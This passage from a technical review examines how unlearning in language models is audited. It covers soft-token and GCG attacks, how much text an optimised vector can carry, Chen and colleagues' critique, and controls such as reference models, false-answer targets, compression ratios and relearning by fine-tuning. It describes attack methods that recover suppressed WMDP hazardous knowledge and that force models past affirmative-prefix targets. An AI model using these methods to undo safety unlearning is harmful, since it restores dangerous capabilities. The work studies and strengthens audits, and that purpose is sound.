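The vectors also don't seem to share a common code. Vectors that reproduce the same text equally well can lie far apart and in nearly unrelated directions. Tarasov and colleagues found 256 directions that worked for 50 texts, but when they used the same directions for 50 new texts, the average length of the reproduced text fell from 742 tokens to 9.

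This is good evidence that the vectors are brittle, but weaker evidence that they contain no usable meaning. The original text was still in the input during the benchmark tests, so the tests measured how much the vector interferes with reading that text, not whether the model could answer questions from the vector alone. A vector optimised to start a recitation could easily disrupt an answer even if it also contained a good summary.

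### Many tokens in a single pass

In the experiments so far, the model has each earlier token in its input when it predicts the next, so it can use them as a guide. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed the text from the input. They optimised two vectors and gave the model the first one followed by repeated copies of the second, filling as many positions as the text has tokens. The model had to predict the whole text in one pass, one token at each position.

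Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words this way, again with at least 99% of tokens correct. The longest natural texts had a total cross-entropy of about 1,650 to 1,760 bits, roughly a third of the gain that Kuratov and colleagues measured with one vector and ordinary generation.

With one vector repeated at every position, the method failed even on texts of two tokens, where it got 45% of tokens right. The architecture of Llama models can explain this, because a token's position affects only how strongly attention weights each earlier position. If all the inputs are identical, any weighted average of them is the same, so the model has to predict the same token everywhere. A different first vector allows the predictions to vary, because its share of the attention can change from one position to the next.

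Familiarity again made no consistent difference. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens each of old books, new fan fiction and text it had generated itself, though its own text might be expected to be the easiest. The test used widely spaced lengths, so small differences would not have shown.

Mezentsev and Oseledets also found some structure in the vectors. They generated several continuations of the same passage and compared their vectors with those for continuations of other passages. Vectors for continuations of the same passage were closer together, even when the texts were no more alike. The vectors therefore seem to reflect something about the context a text came from, and may do more than steer the model.

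### What theory says about forcing an output

No theorem determines exactly which texts a vector can make a given trained model produce, but several results set limits or show what is possible in principle. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to limit what prompts made of real tokens can do. If a model's loss on an answer is at most $\alpha$, the answer has a probability of at least $e^{-\alpha}$. Since the probabilities of all answers sum to at most 1, a single prompt can achieve this loss for at most $e^{\alpha}$ answers. There are far fewer short prompts than long answers, so for any model and any question, there are some long answers for which no short prompt achieves this loss.

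Twenty tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary can encode at most about 340 bits. In practice, a single vector has given Llama-3.1-8B more than ten times that much information.

Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently. The proof uses transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that encode logic puzzles in their weights, so it doesn't show how hard the search is for a real model.

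Other theorems show that prompts can do more. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. According to *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), prompts and trained prefixes can make suitable pretrained transformers approximate a very wide range of functions. Both results require the right weights, and the prompts can be impractically long. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that one published construction would need more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers in its prompt to memorise two short input-output pairs.

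Meyer and colleagues prove that, for any transformer, the number of input–output pairs a prompt can make the model memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and has a ceiling however long the prompt is. The linear limit fits the nearly linear growth that Kuratov and colleagues observed. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a dataset of two examples that no trained prompt can make a one-layer transformer memorise, because the examples share a token and require incompatible outputs for it.

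A further limit concerns attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that added vectors cannot change how a model divides its attention among the tokens of the actual content. In a single layer this is easy to see. If the attention scores of the content tokens are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the added vector has the score $s_v$, the weight on token $j$ is

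$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_v}+\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}.$$

The vector takes a share of the total attention, but the ratio between the weights of two content tokens, $e^{s_j-s_k}$, stays the same. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that, in experiments, trained prefixes changed attention patterns significantly. Both findings can be right, because an added vector changes the activations that later layers receive, which changes the attention scores there. A measurement of the whole pattern would also include the vector's own share.

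Real training runs show limits too. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. Trained vectors then improved its predictions when there were only two kinds of coin, but could not make them optimal. Changing the weights allowed more flexibility.

Most of these limits apply when one prompt has to make a model respond correctly to many different inputs. An attack that optimises a separate vector for each question needs much less, since the model only has to produce one fixed text. The experiments with random words show that current models can produce fixed texts hundreds of tokens long in this way.

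### The consequence for audits

The studies of vector capacity did not test unlearned models, so we can only infer the implications for unlearning from their measurements. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and the unlearned model gives each one a probability of about one in a million. Encoding the answer then takes about 20 bits per token, or 400 bits in total. A single vector supplied more than 4,500 bits to Llama-3.1-8B and about 1,800 to Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a much smaller relative of the Llama 2 models common in unlearning research. If the optimisation target contains the answer, we should therefore expect the optimisation to succeed whether or not the weights still hold the answer.

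A successful attack is therefore very weak evidence of residual knowledge, because success is about equally likely whether or not the model retains the knowledge. Failure isn't strong evidence of removal either. If a vector with more than ten times the capacity it needs still doesn't produce the answer, the search probably went wrong or the unlearning method disrupts how the model processes the vector.

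The inference does not apply to attacks that target only an affirmative start. The vector has just as much spare capacity in these attacks, but the target contains no answer for it to encode. The capacity results therefore give no reason to doubt that the Harry Potter model still knew who Sirius Black was.

The objection that the vector itself could supply the answers is also weaker for universal vectors. Forty answers of 400 bits each come to 16,000 bits, more than three times the measured capacity of one vector on Llama-3.1-8B. If a single vector made a model of that size give all forty correctly, some of the information probably came from the weights. This would not prove it, because the vector contains 65,536 bits and a better search might use more of them. Four or more vectors could hold all the answers even at the measured capacity.

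The effort an attack requires could still help show whether a model retains a fact, even when the attack's success does not. An answer to which the model already assigns high probability needs fewer bits from the vector, and Tarasov and colleagues found that high-probability tokens also take fewer optimisation steps. But an unlearned model may assign an answer low probability either because the fact is gone or because training has suppressed it, and the vector has to supply more bits in both cases.

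## When the target contains the answer: the case against soft-token audits

If one vector can encode a page of text, an audit that optimises vectors towards the forgotten answer should succeed on any model, including one that never learned the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on models that had never seen the forget set, models trained on it, and models that had then unlearned it. They conclude that attacks using these optimised vectors, which they call soft tokens, cannot reliably audit unlearning. Their evidence is convincing where the target is the answer itself, but they did not test affirmative starts, the kind of target that recovered facts from the Harry Potter model.

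### Counting the vectors an answer needs

In the audit, Chen and colleagues count how many vectors it takes to make a model give the complete correct answer, and treat a higher count after unlearning as a sign that the unlearning worked. For a TOFU question about Carmen Montenegro, the target would be the whole sentence saying that she writes historical fiction. They start with one vector and double the number, up to 16, whenever 3,000 steps of optimisation fail. They repeat the procedure five times per question and average the results.

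Counting the optimised vectors has some logic behind it. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) independently proposes their number as a proxy for how much information a prompt must supply to produce a given behaviour.

For TOFU, Chen and colleagues tried seven unlearning methods on chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, using the largest forget set, which covers 20 authors. One method trains the model to say it does not know, and two use KL, a penalty for moving away from another model's predictions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of vectors needed.

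| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before any TOFU training | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| Unlearned: refusal training | 3.40 ± 3.20 | 3.33 ± 3.09 |
| Unlearned: gradient ascent | 3.34 ± 3.97 | 3.21 ± 3.87 |
| Unlearned: gradient difference | 3.06 ± 3.34 | 3.11 ± 3.40 |
| Unlearned: knowledge distillation (KL) | 3.08 ± 3.31 | 3.12 ± 3.17 |
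| Unlearned: NPO | 3.11 ± 3.27 | 3.12 ± 3.27 |
| Unlearned: NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 ± 3.24 | 3.16 ± 3.16 |
| Unlearned: NPO with KL | 3.23 ± 3.62 | 3.24 ± 3.57 |

The unlearned, fine-tuned and base models all need about the same number of vectors. If only the unlearned and fine-tuned models matched, that could mean unlearning had failed, and Chen and colleagues agree that most of these unlearning methods are weak. But the base version of Llama 2 came out before TOFU, so it cannot have learned anything about the fictional authors, and its average is only 0.12 higher than after fine-tuning. Llama 3's average is 0.10 lower before fine-tuning than after, though it came out after TOFU, so Chen and colleagues can't rule out that its training data included the benchmark. Since the number of vectors barely changes when a model learns all the answers, it is unlikely to reveal whether the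 model has forgotten them.

When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough to elicit every answer.

The Harry Potter experiment is less informative. Eldan and Russinovich had not published a complete question set, so Chen and colleagues used the passages that accompany the unlearned model online and added 20 trivia questions and answers written by Llama 2. The unlearned model needed 4.63 vectors on average with the plain prompt format, 6.50 when two line breaks followed the prompt, and 4.12 in chat format. Three difficult prompts account for much of these averages, and without them the chat average falls to 1.61. Llama 3, which had not unlearned the books, needed 5.61.

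Chen and colleagues left out the original Llama 2 because it had generated some of the test data, so the experiment doesn't compare the model before and after unlearning. They also report that, in chat format, the unlearned model produced all the supposedly forgotten information when they rephrased the questions by hand. This is much better evidence of residual knowledge than the vector counts, since nobody had tuned the wording by gradient descent.

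### What the counts can and cannot show

Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models using Welch's t-test, which gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true averages were equal. No difference was significant at the usual 5% level. The smallest p-value on TOFU was 0.509, for the comparison between the fine-tuned Llama 2 and the one trained to refuse.

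The p-value of 0.509 does not establish that the two models are equal. The standard deviations in the table are about as large as the averages, so the test could easily miss a real difference. Together, these figures imply that the test used only about 47 values per model, although the forget set has 400 questions. With so few values, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 fewer vectors after refusal training to about 1.8 more. The data are therefore compatible with unlearning raising the number of vectors needed by as much as 60%. With one value for each of the 400 questions, the same averages and standard deviations would have given a p-value of about 0.05.

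The test also treats the two models' results as independent samples, even though both models were given the same questions. Comparing the counts question by question would remove the variation caused by some answers being harder to elicit than others.

All seven unlearned Llama 2 models needed slightly more vectors than the fine-tuned one. This faint pattern doesn't recur in Llama 3, where two unlearned models needed more, four needed fewer and one needed the same number.

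Counting vectors is also a very coarse measure of difficulty. The number doubles after each failure, so a question that needs five vectors scores 8, and one that needs nine scores 16. A single vector carried almost 1,000 bits in Chen and colleagues' own test with random strings, more than twice what a very improbable 20-token answer needs. One vector should therefore be enough for most answers in every model. Averages around three mostly reflect searches that ran out of steps, as the results with 10,000 steps confirm.

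The scale also omits zero, because the audit always adds at least one vector. Maini and colleagues found that Llama 2 gives TOFU answers almost word for word after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model should need no added vectors for most questions. The base model cannot give these answers unaided. The added vector starts from a randomly chosen token, which may well disrupt an answer the model would otherwise have given. The audit therefore misses the clearest difference between a model that has learned the answers and one that has not.

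A finer measure of effort might detect differences that the vector count misses. But the main objection to this kind of audit does not depend on the t-tests. Vectors made the base model produce answers it had never learned, so getting a model to produce an answer this way is not evidence that it has stored the answer.

### Random strings

To confirm where the text comes from, Chen and colleagues also optimised vectors to produce random strings. They drew each character at random from the 94 printable ASCII characters other than the space, and gave the model only the vectors, without a question. One vector produced strings of 150 characters, and ten produced strings of over 400. They tested five strings at each length and restarted stalled searches from a different starting point, up to ten times per string. Their introduction gives these lengths in tokens, but their description of the experiment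 gives them in characters.

Each random character carries $\log_2 94 \approx 6.55$ bits, so the strings contain about

$$150 \times \log_2 94 \approx 983 \quad\text{and}\quad 400 \times \log_2 94 \approx 2{,}622$$

bits. The model could not have memorised them, and the chance of guessing the shorter one is $2^{-983}$. The information that identifies each string must have come from the vectors, although the model's weights still did the work of turning them into text.

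These amounts are below the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured with lists of random words, about 4,500 bits for one vector on Llama-3.1-8B and 2,300 on Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues do not say which model produced their strings, though their other experiments used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Chen and colleagues' results, ten vectors carried less than three times as much as one, whereas Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The two findings are compatible, because limited computing power kept Chen and colleagues from trying longer strings or more vectors, and they do not present their results as upper limits.

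They also checked whether the optimised vectors reveal what a model knows. They trained a classifier to tell single vectors optimised on the base model from those optimised on the fine-tuned model, then applied it to vectors from the unlearned models. It could separate the examples it had trained on, but it did not clearly assign the unlearned models to either group. This result is hard to interpret because nobody knew independently whether unlearning had worked, and therefore whether the vectors should have resembled the base model's or the fine-tuned model's.

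### What a success shows under each kind of target

How much a success should change an auditor's mind depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{fact stored})}{\Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{fact absent})}.$$

In Chen and colleagues' results, both probabilities are close to 1 when the target is the full answer and the search is long enough. Their ratio is then also about 1, so the auditor learns nothing about the weights.

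With an affirmative start, a model that lacks the fact has to guess it. Suppose a model that stores a name gives it in 20% of attacks, and a model that lacks the name guesses it in 1%. A correct answer is then twenty times as likely if the model has stored the name, so each success is informative even though four out of five attacks on such a model fail. The table shows how this applies to the question of who Harry Potter's godfather is.

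| Target | Example | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative start | "Harry's godfather is" | The name probably came from the weights, unless it is easy to guess |
| True answers to other questions | The names of Harry's best friends | The model may have stored the godfather's name, or the vector may have taught it patterns that help it guess |
| Start of the true answer | "Sirius" | The word in the target shows nothing, but the words after it may be evidence if they are hard to guess |
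| Complete true answer | "Sirius Black" | The input can force the model to produce the name, whatever the weights contain |

Chen and colleagues' experiments all use the last kind of target. They note that GCG often forces only the beginning of a reply, but say it is unclear whether this would bring out specific unlearned passages and leave the question to future work. *Soft Prompt Threats*, one of the papers they cite for the attack, had already used affirmative openings as targets for vectors. The random strings do not undermine its results, because its targets contained no answers for the vectors to encode.

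A little information can still enter through the choice of vectors. If an auditor saves 100 vectors during a search and counts the attack as successful when any of them produces the answer, the auditor is using the answer to pick out the successful vector. A choice among 100 vectors conveys at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. That is far too little to specify an unusual name, but it could be enough when there are only a few plausible answers. Historical fiction, for instance, is one of a few common genres, so a model with no information about Carmen Montenegro might produce it by chance.

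Training on true answers to other questions carries a different risk, which *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* demonstrates with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. The experimenters fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, even though they concerned other invented people. The training must have taught the model something about how the questions and answers were written, or which options tended to be correct. This experiment changed the model's weights, but vectors could pick up the same patterns. Success on new questions therefore rules out simple copying of the training answers, but it doesn't rule out learning these patterns.

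### Suffixes of real tokens can leak answers too

The same problem arises with attacks that use real tokens, provided the target is short enough. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) try to detect suppressed knowledge from a model's hidden states, without attacking it. Their method compares the hidden states for a question, such as one about Harry Potter, with those for a copy in which invented names replace the real ones. If the differences point in similar directions across many questions, the researchers take this as a sign that the model knows the subject. To see whether these measurements predict how much an attacker could recover, they ran four attacks, including GCG, on unlearned models.

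For the GCG attack, Peleg and colleagues optimised a 20-token suffix to make the model begin its reply with the first eight tokens of the correct answer. Their targets therefore contained part of the answer, whereas those in the original GCG paper expressed agreement to a request without supplying the requested information. Peleg and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as that paper's affirmative-prefix strategy. They used only the five questions with the shortest answers, so eight tokens may often have covered the whole answer. A reply counted as a success if it contained a keyword from the answer or shared enough words with it, and repeating the target could satisfy either test.

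A 20-token suffix is long enough to encode an eight-token answer. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the suffix can hold about 299 bits, and any eight tokens need at most 120. GCG may not find a suitable suffix, because its search is much less powerful than optimising vectors, but if it does, the suffix could contain the answer.

The scores give another reason for caution. GCG succeeded on all five questions for each of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare when applied to Llama 2 models unlearned with RMU. The unmodified Llama 2 scored zero on all three subjects, as did the unmodified versions of the other two models. For Harry Potter, unlearning had left the model's average word overlap with the correct answers unchanged at 0.131. If the suffixes were recovering stored knowledge, the original model should have done at least as well as this barely altered copy. The zeros may mean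 that the attack did not run properly on the unmodified models. The paper's results are also inconsistent, since Llama 3 scores zero under every unlearning method according to a figure caption but has perfect scores for several of them in the detailed results.

Peleg and colleagues did not run this attack on a subject the models had never learned, so we don't know how many of the successes reflect residual knowledge. This also affects their main claim. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, GCG succeeded more often where the hidden states for different questions were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Their theory associates such variety with ignorance. They suggest that more varied hidden states give the search more directions to exploit, but these models could also be easier to force into repeating a short target, which would produce the same correlation.

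An experiment in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* was meant to show that enhanced GCG prefixes can also inject answers. The researchers trained a small Llama model on WMDP's biology questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on that model. Placing the prefix before the questions raised the accuracy of a copy without this training from 39.9% to 53.8%. The paper concludes that a prefix can inject knowledge of the forget set.

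The prefix may have carried something over from the overfitted model, or it may have helped the copy without the extra training to use what it already knew or to choose more reliably among the four letters. Optimising a prefix in the same way on a model without the extra training would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The result does show that a prefix can add 14 percentage points to the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning, so a gain of that size on an unlearned model need not mean that the prefix has reversed the unlearning.

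### How later work received the critique

In their survey *SoK*, Ren and colleagues accept Chen and colleagues' conclusion and attribute it to injection, where the optimised vectors supply the forgotten knowledge and produce false positives. But they also say the attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* optimises towards the true response to each question, which is not how that paper's unlearning tests worked. Readers could easily conclude that the critique discredits the facts recovered from the Harry Potter model, although the attacks that recovered them had different targets.

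Shankar and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. In their 2026 survey, they count embedding-space attacks among the ways to recover hidden knowledge. They don't separate targets that contain the answer from targets that don't, so a reader cannot tell which results are evidence of residual knowledge.

Chen and colleagues later softened their claim. In their February 2025 preprint, they called soft token attacks "an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning". In the abstract of the version published that November, they wrote that the attacks "can be" inadequate "in a strong auditor setting" and that auditors must use them carefully. The title still says that soft token attacks cannot reliably audit unlearning. This claim is broader than the experiments support, because an auditor who optimises only towards an affirmative start is also using a soft token attack.

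## Controls that separate stored knowledge from injected answers

An optimised vector can help a model guess a fact the model never stored, because the facts used to train the vector may resemble those used to test it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) measured this effect in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Their vectors raised BERT's accuracy on LAMA, a benchmark of facts, 6.4 percentage points above that of the best real-token prompts. To find out whether BERT stored that many more facts than earlier tests had shown, they repeated the training on networks that could not have stored any facts.

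### Learning and learning to recall

LAMA contains about 34,000 facts of 41 types, such as people's birthplaces and the makers of products. Each fact becomes a sentence with a blank, like "Dante was born in ___", and BERT scores a point if its most likely word for the blank is correct.

For each type of fact, Zhong and colleagues trained vectors on 800 examples that are not in LAMA. Although Dante's birthplace gives no clue to John Donne's, many facts follow patterns that a vector can pick up from its training examples. Antarctica is the correct answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about which continent a place is in, and the name "Chevrolet Impala" contains the name of the car's maker. Zhong and colleagues call picking up such patterns learning. They distinguish it from learning to recall, in which the vector becomes a better prompt for a fact the model already stores. Both raise accuracy,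 but only learning to recall reveals anything about the weights.

Two of the controls used no language model. One always gave the most common answer for the type of fact, and the other also used the words in the subject's name. Two others used vectors trained on copies of BERT, one with all its weights random and one with only its embeddings random.

| Method | Accuracy on LAMA (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 17.3 |
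| Answer predicted from the words in the name | 24.6 |
| Vectors, all weights random | 16.6 |
| Vectors, only the embeddings random | 20.3 |
| Vectors, normal BERT | 48.6 |

The figures for the two randomised networks are averages of the results Zhong and colleagues list for each type of fact. A network with random weights stores no facts, so all its correct answers came from the vectors' training. In nearly every case, the vector had made the network repeat the most common answer.

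A test on a random network can also understate how much a search injects answers. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for real tokens, scored 0% on the random network, presumably because such a network is hard to steer. On normal BERT, however, it found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six types of fact. One of them made BERT answer "bishop" for every person whose position it was asked about, although AutoPrompt's developers had tried to keep correct answers out of the prompts. Even adding the word "a" to the end of the prompt "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

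Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into easy facts, which at least one of three models trained only on the training facts could predict, and hard facts, which none of them could.

| Prompt | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Optimised vectors | 75.6 | 33.0 |

The vectors' lead over AutoPrompt is 6.3 points on the hard facts, almost the same as on the whole benchmark, so it doesn't depend on the facts that were easiest to guess. But their lead over handwritten prompts shrinks from 17.5 points on all facts to 8.7 on the hard ones. Some hard facts may also follow patterns that the three models missed.

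Trained vectors can also hide a model's knowledge. They made BERT place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. On questions about countries and their capitals, where the training facts barely help with guessing, handwritten prompts scored 68.0% and the best vectors only 60.7%. An auditor should therefore try ordinary questions as well as optimised vectors.

### An invented audit of 100 questions

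In an unlearning audit, a reference model is a better control than a random network because it has the same language ability as the unlearned model and lacks only the forget set. The following example uses invented numbers to show how it works with four other controls.

An auditor has 100 questions about fictional authors whom a model has unlearned. The auditor optimises one universal vector on 20 of them, using the true answers as targets, and then asks all 100 questions. The unlearned model answers 58 correctly, which looks like a serious failure of unlearning. The table adds the controls.

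| Invented result | Unlearned model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 20 training questions | 20 | 20 |
| Correct on the 80 other questions | 38 | 22 |
| Correct on the same 80, no vector | 14 | 10 |
| True answers forced by separate vectors | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| False answers forced by separate vectors | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Bits needed for a true answer, on average | 18 | 24 |
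| Bits needed for a false answer, on average | 24 | 24 |

Testing on held-out facts detects copying. The vector may contain the answers to its 20 training questions, and the reference model also answers those correctly, so the auditor discards them. That leaves 38 correct answers to the other 80 questions.

Running the same attack on the reference model helps estimate how many correct answers could come from learned patterns and lucky guesses. The auditor optimises a new vector for this model, since a vector tuned to one model's weights may do nothing in another, but keeps the training questions, number of steps and number of attempts the same. The reference model answers 22 questions correctly, 16 fewer than the unlearned model. Suppose the unlearned model alone answered 21 questions correctly, and the reference model alone answered 5 others. If the two models were equally good, a split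 at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 400 audits.

Running the same number of attempts without the vector shows how much repetition alone achieves. If the attack supplies an affirmative opening, these attempts need the same one. Here the unlearned model answers 14 questions without the vector and the reference model answers 10, a gap that could easily be chance. The vector added 24 correct answers for the unlearned model and 12 for the reference model. If the vector learned as much from the training facts in both cases, about half of the answers it added for the unlearned model came from that information, and the rest came from learning to make the model recall stored knowledge.

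An auditor can use false answers to test whether an attack forces output rather than recovering stored knowledge. For each of the 80 questions, the auditor optimises one vector towards the true answer and another towards an equally plausible false one, such as a different city with a name of similar length. In both models, every vector produces its target answer. An auditor who had tried only the true answers might have reported that the models still stored every fact. Chen, Xu and colleagues found the same problem when vectors made a base model produce TOFU answers it had never learned.

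Measuring the information a vector must supply can reveal a difference between true and false answers that success rates don't show. To make an answer almost certain, the vector must supply about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the answer's probability without the vector. The unlearned model needs 18 bits for a true answer and 24 for a false one, so without the vector it makes true answers about $2^6 = 64$ times as probable as comparable false ones. The reference model shows no such preference.

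The difference can also go the other way. If unlearning had made the true answers less likely, they might need 30 bits, more than the false ones. The model would still differ from one that never learned the facts, but the unlearning run could have caused that difference, because it trains on those same answers.

The auditor's choice of vectors can also add information about the answers. Picking the best of ten saved vectors for the whole test adds at most 3.3 bits, but picking the best one separately for each of 80 questions can add up to 266 bits. That is enough to specify 33 city names at 8 bits each, so the auditor must be able to choose from the same vectors in the same way when testing the reference model.

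After these checks, the auditor can say that the unlearned model retained some of the facts, but not which of its 38 correct answers it recalled and which it guessed. The Harry Potter model has no reference model, so the auditor has to estimate the rate of correct guesses in some other way, but can still use held-out questions, false answers and attempts without a vector.

### The adversarial compression ratio

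Another way to limit what the input can contribute is to compare its length with the length of the text it produces. Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced this measure, the adversarial compression ratio, in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. For a text $y$ it is

$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model write $y$ exactly, and the bars count tokens. If a prompt of 12 tokens produces a passage of 60, the ratio is 5. Twelve tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary can hold at most about 180 bits, whereas 60 arbitrary tokens need about 900, so the model must have supplied much of the passage.

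A model can supply text without having memorised that passage, as when it writes out the numbers from one to a hundred after a short prompt. A low ratio can also mean that the search missed the shortest prompt. The ratio works only for prompts made of real tokens, since a single vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 1,568 tokens of fan fiction it had never seen. For vectors, an auditor would have to compare information gain instead of length.

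Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used the ratio with a retrained model as the control. They designed the network for unlearning from the start. Some neurons are active for all text, while each source of training text also activates its own small, fixed selection from a large pool. Updates from every other source interfere in the shared neurons, so information specific to one source tends to end up in that source's neurons. To unlearn the source, the developer switches those neurons off.

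For the Harry Potter test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on web text and all seven books, and a second of the same size on the web text alone. The first model predicted the books better than the second when its Harry Potter neurons were on. With those neurons off, it matched the second model on the books' text and on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. The researchers then used GCG to search for prompts that would bring out text from the books, and the two models had similar compression ratios.

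This comparison is much more informative than a low ratio alone, because text that is easy to predict should raise the ratio in both models. It still relies on GCG, which can miss stored knowledge. The experiments also tested the model with the neurons switched off but their weights still in place, so anyone with the weights could switch the neurons back on. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer can set those weights to zero instead.

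An experiment on Wikipedia shows why unlearning should be judged against a model retrained without the source, rather than against complete ignorance of the facts in it. The experiment treated about six million articles as separate sources and looked at facts that appeared in only one article. A model retrained without that article could still predict some of them, apparently from related articles. An audit that required every such fact to disappear would have counted these correct predictions as failures of unlearning.

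### Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts

Fine-tuning an unlearned model gives different evidence of residual knowledge because it needs no optimised input. Deeb and Roger's test, now a standard check on new unlearning methods, fine-tunes the model on four fifths of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. RMU lowered accuracy on held-out WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, but fine-tuning on the other questions raised it to 54.6%.

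Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why training on some facts restores others. Activations for forget-set text vary mostly along a few directions, and unlearning mainly changes the activations along these. Many facts share the same directions, so reversing the change for some facts reverses it for the others too. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, their simplified theory predicts that $T$ steps of fine-tuning undo a share of about

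$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

of the change in that direction, where $c$ is a positive constant. Directions with high variance recover within a few steps, and those with low variance hardly recover at all.

They therefore designed a method that acts on the low-variance directions. In its strongest combination with two existing techniques, accuracy was 25.9% after unlearning and only 31.6% after fine-tuning. This is much better protection, but it doesn't prove that the facts were removed. According to the researchers' theory, changes along these directions are hard to reverse, so the facts could remain in the weights, suppressed more durably.

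Even if the facts are independent of one another, fine-tuning may also teach the model patterns in how the questions and answers are written. Fine-tuning a reference model in the same way would show how large this effect is. Ghosal and colleagues included such a model, retrained without the Harry Potter books, when they fine-tuned on part of the text and measured the loss on the rest. A model unlearned with NPO recovered within ten steps, while their model with the neurons off learned at about the same rate as the reference model.

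### Unrelated text and removed directions

To reduce the risk of teaching the model the answers, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned it on text from outside the forget set. They also tried three methods that don't train the model further. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% before unlearning. DPO is the refusal training they used for comparison.

| Method | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | DPO (%) |
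|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning on ten general biology examples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and two thirds of what NPO had removed. So little text, none of it from the forget set, seems unlikely to have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, but it could have improved the model's general biology or its handling of multiple-choice questions. That possibility is more serious with 1,000 examples, which restored the lost accuracy for all three models. The experiment lacked a control in which a model that never learned the specialised material is fine-tuned on the same examples.

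Direction removal, or orthogonalisation, could leak information from the original model, although one direction per layer leaves little room for separate answers. Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that does not need the original model. An auditor with a reference model could test for leakage by calculating the directions between it and the original model, then removing them from the reference model. If the reference model's accuracy rose, the procedure would be adding information.

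The other two methods add less information to the model. Deleting weights adds no new text, although the choice of weights carries some information because it depends on forget-set data. Deleting only 0.9% of the weights raised the RMU model's accuracy by 24 points. The logit lens only reads the intermediate layers, so it can hardly inject an answer except through the choice of the best layer. It is the method least likely to produce a false alarm, but it also missed the most knowledge. It found almost nothing in the RMU model, whose accuracy returned to the original level once the directions were removed.

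Recovery can also fail because the procedure damages the model. Removing the directions from the NPO model lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52.1% to 45.6%. Its biology score of 45.1% may therefore partly reflect this damage, so it can't be used to measure how much NPO erased.

### Information shared by two models

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look for residual knowledge without making the model answer anything. They compare its activations with the original model's and ask how well each set reveals whether a question belongs to the forget set. Let $Y$ be the yes-or-no label and $B$ the original model's activations. The information that $B$ carries about $Y$ splits into two parts:

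$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{lost}} + I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The lost part is present only in the original model, while the shared part, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge, is also present in the unlearned model. To estimate the shared part, they train a simple classifier on each model's activations to predict the label, and they penalize disagreement between the two classifiers. What both can predict while agreeing counts as shared. Since the label has two values, the total cannot exceed one bit.

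The table gives their estimates in bits for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU. The last column adds the two parts.

| Unlearning method | Shared | Lost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
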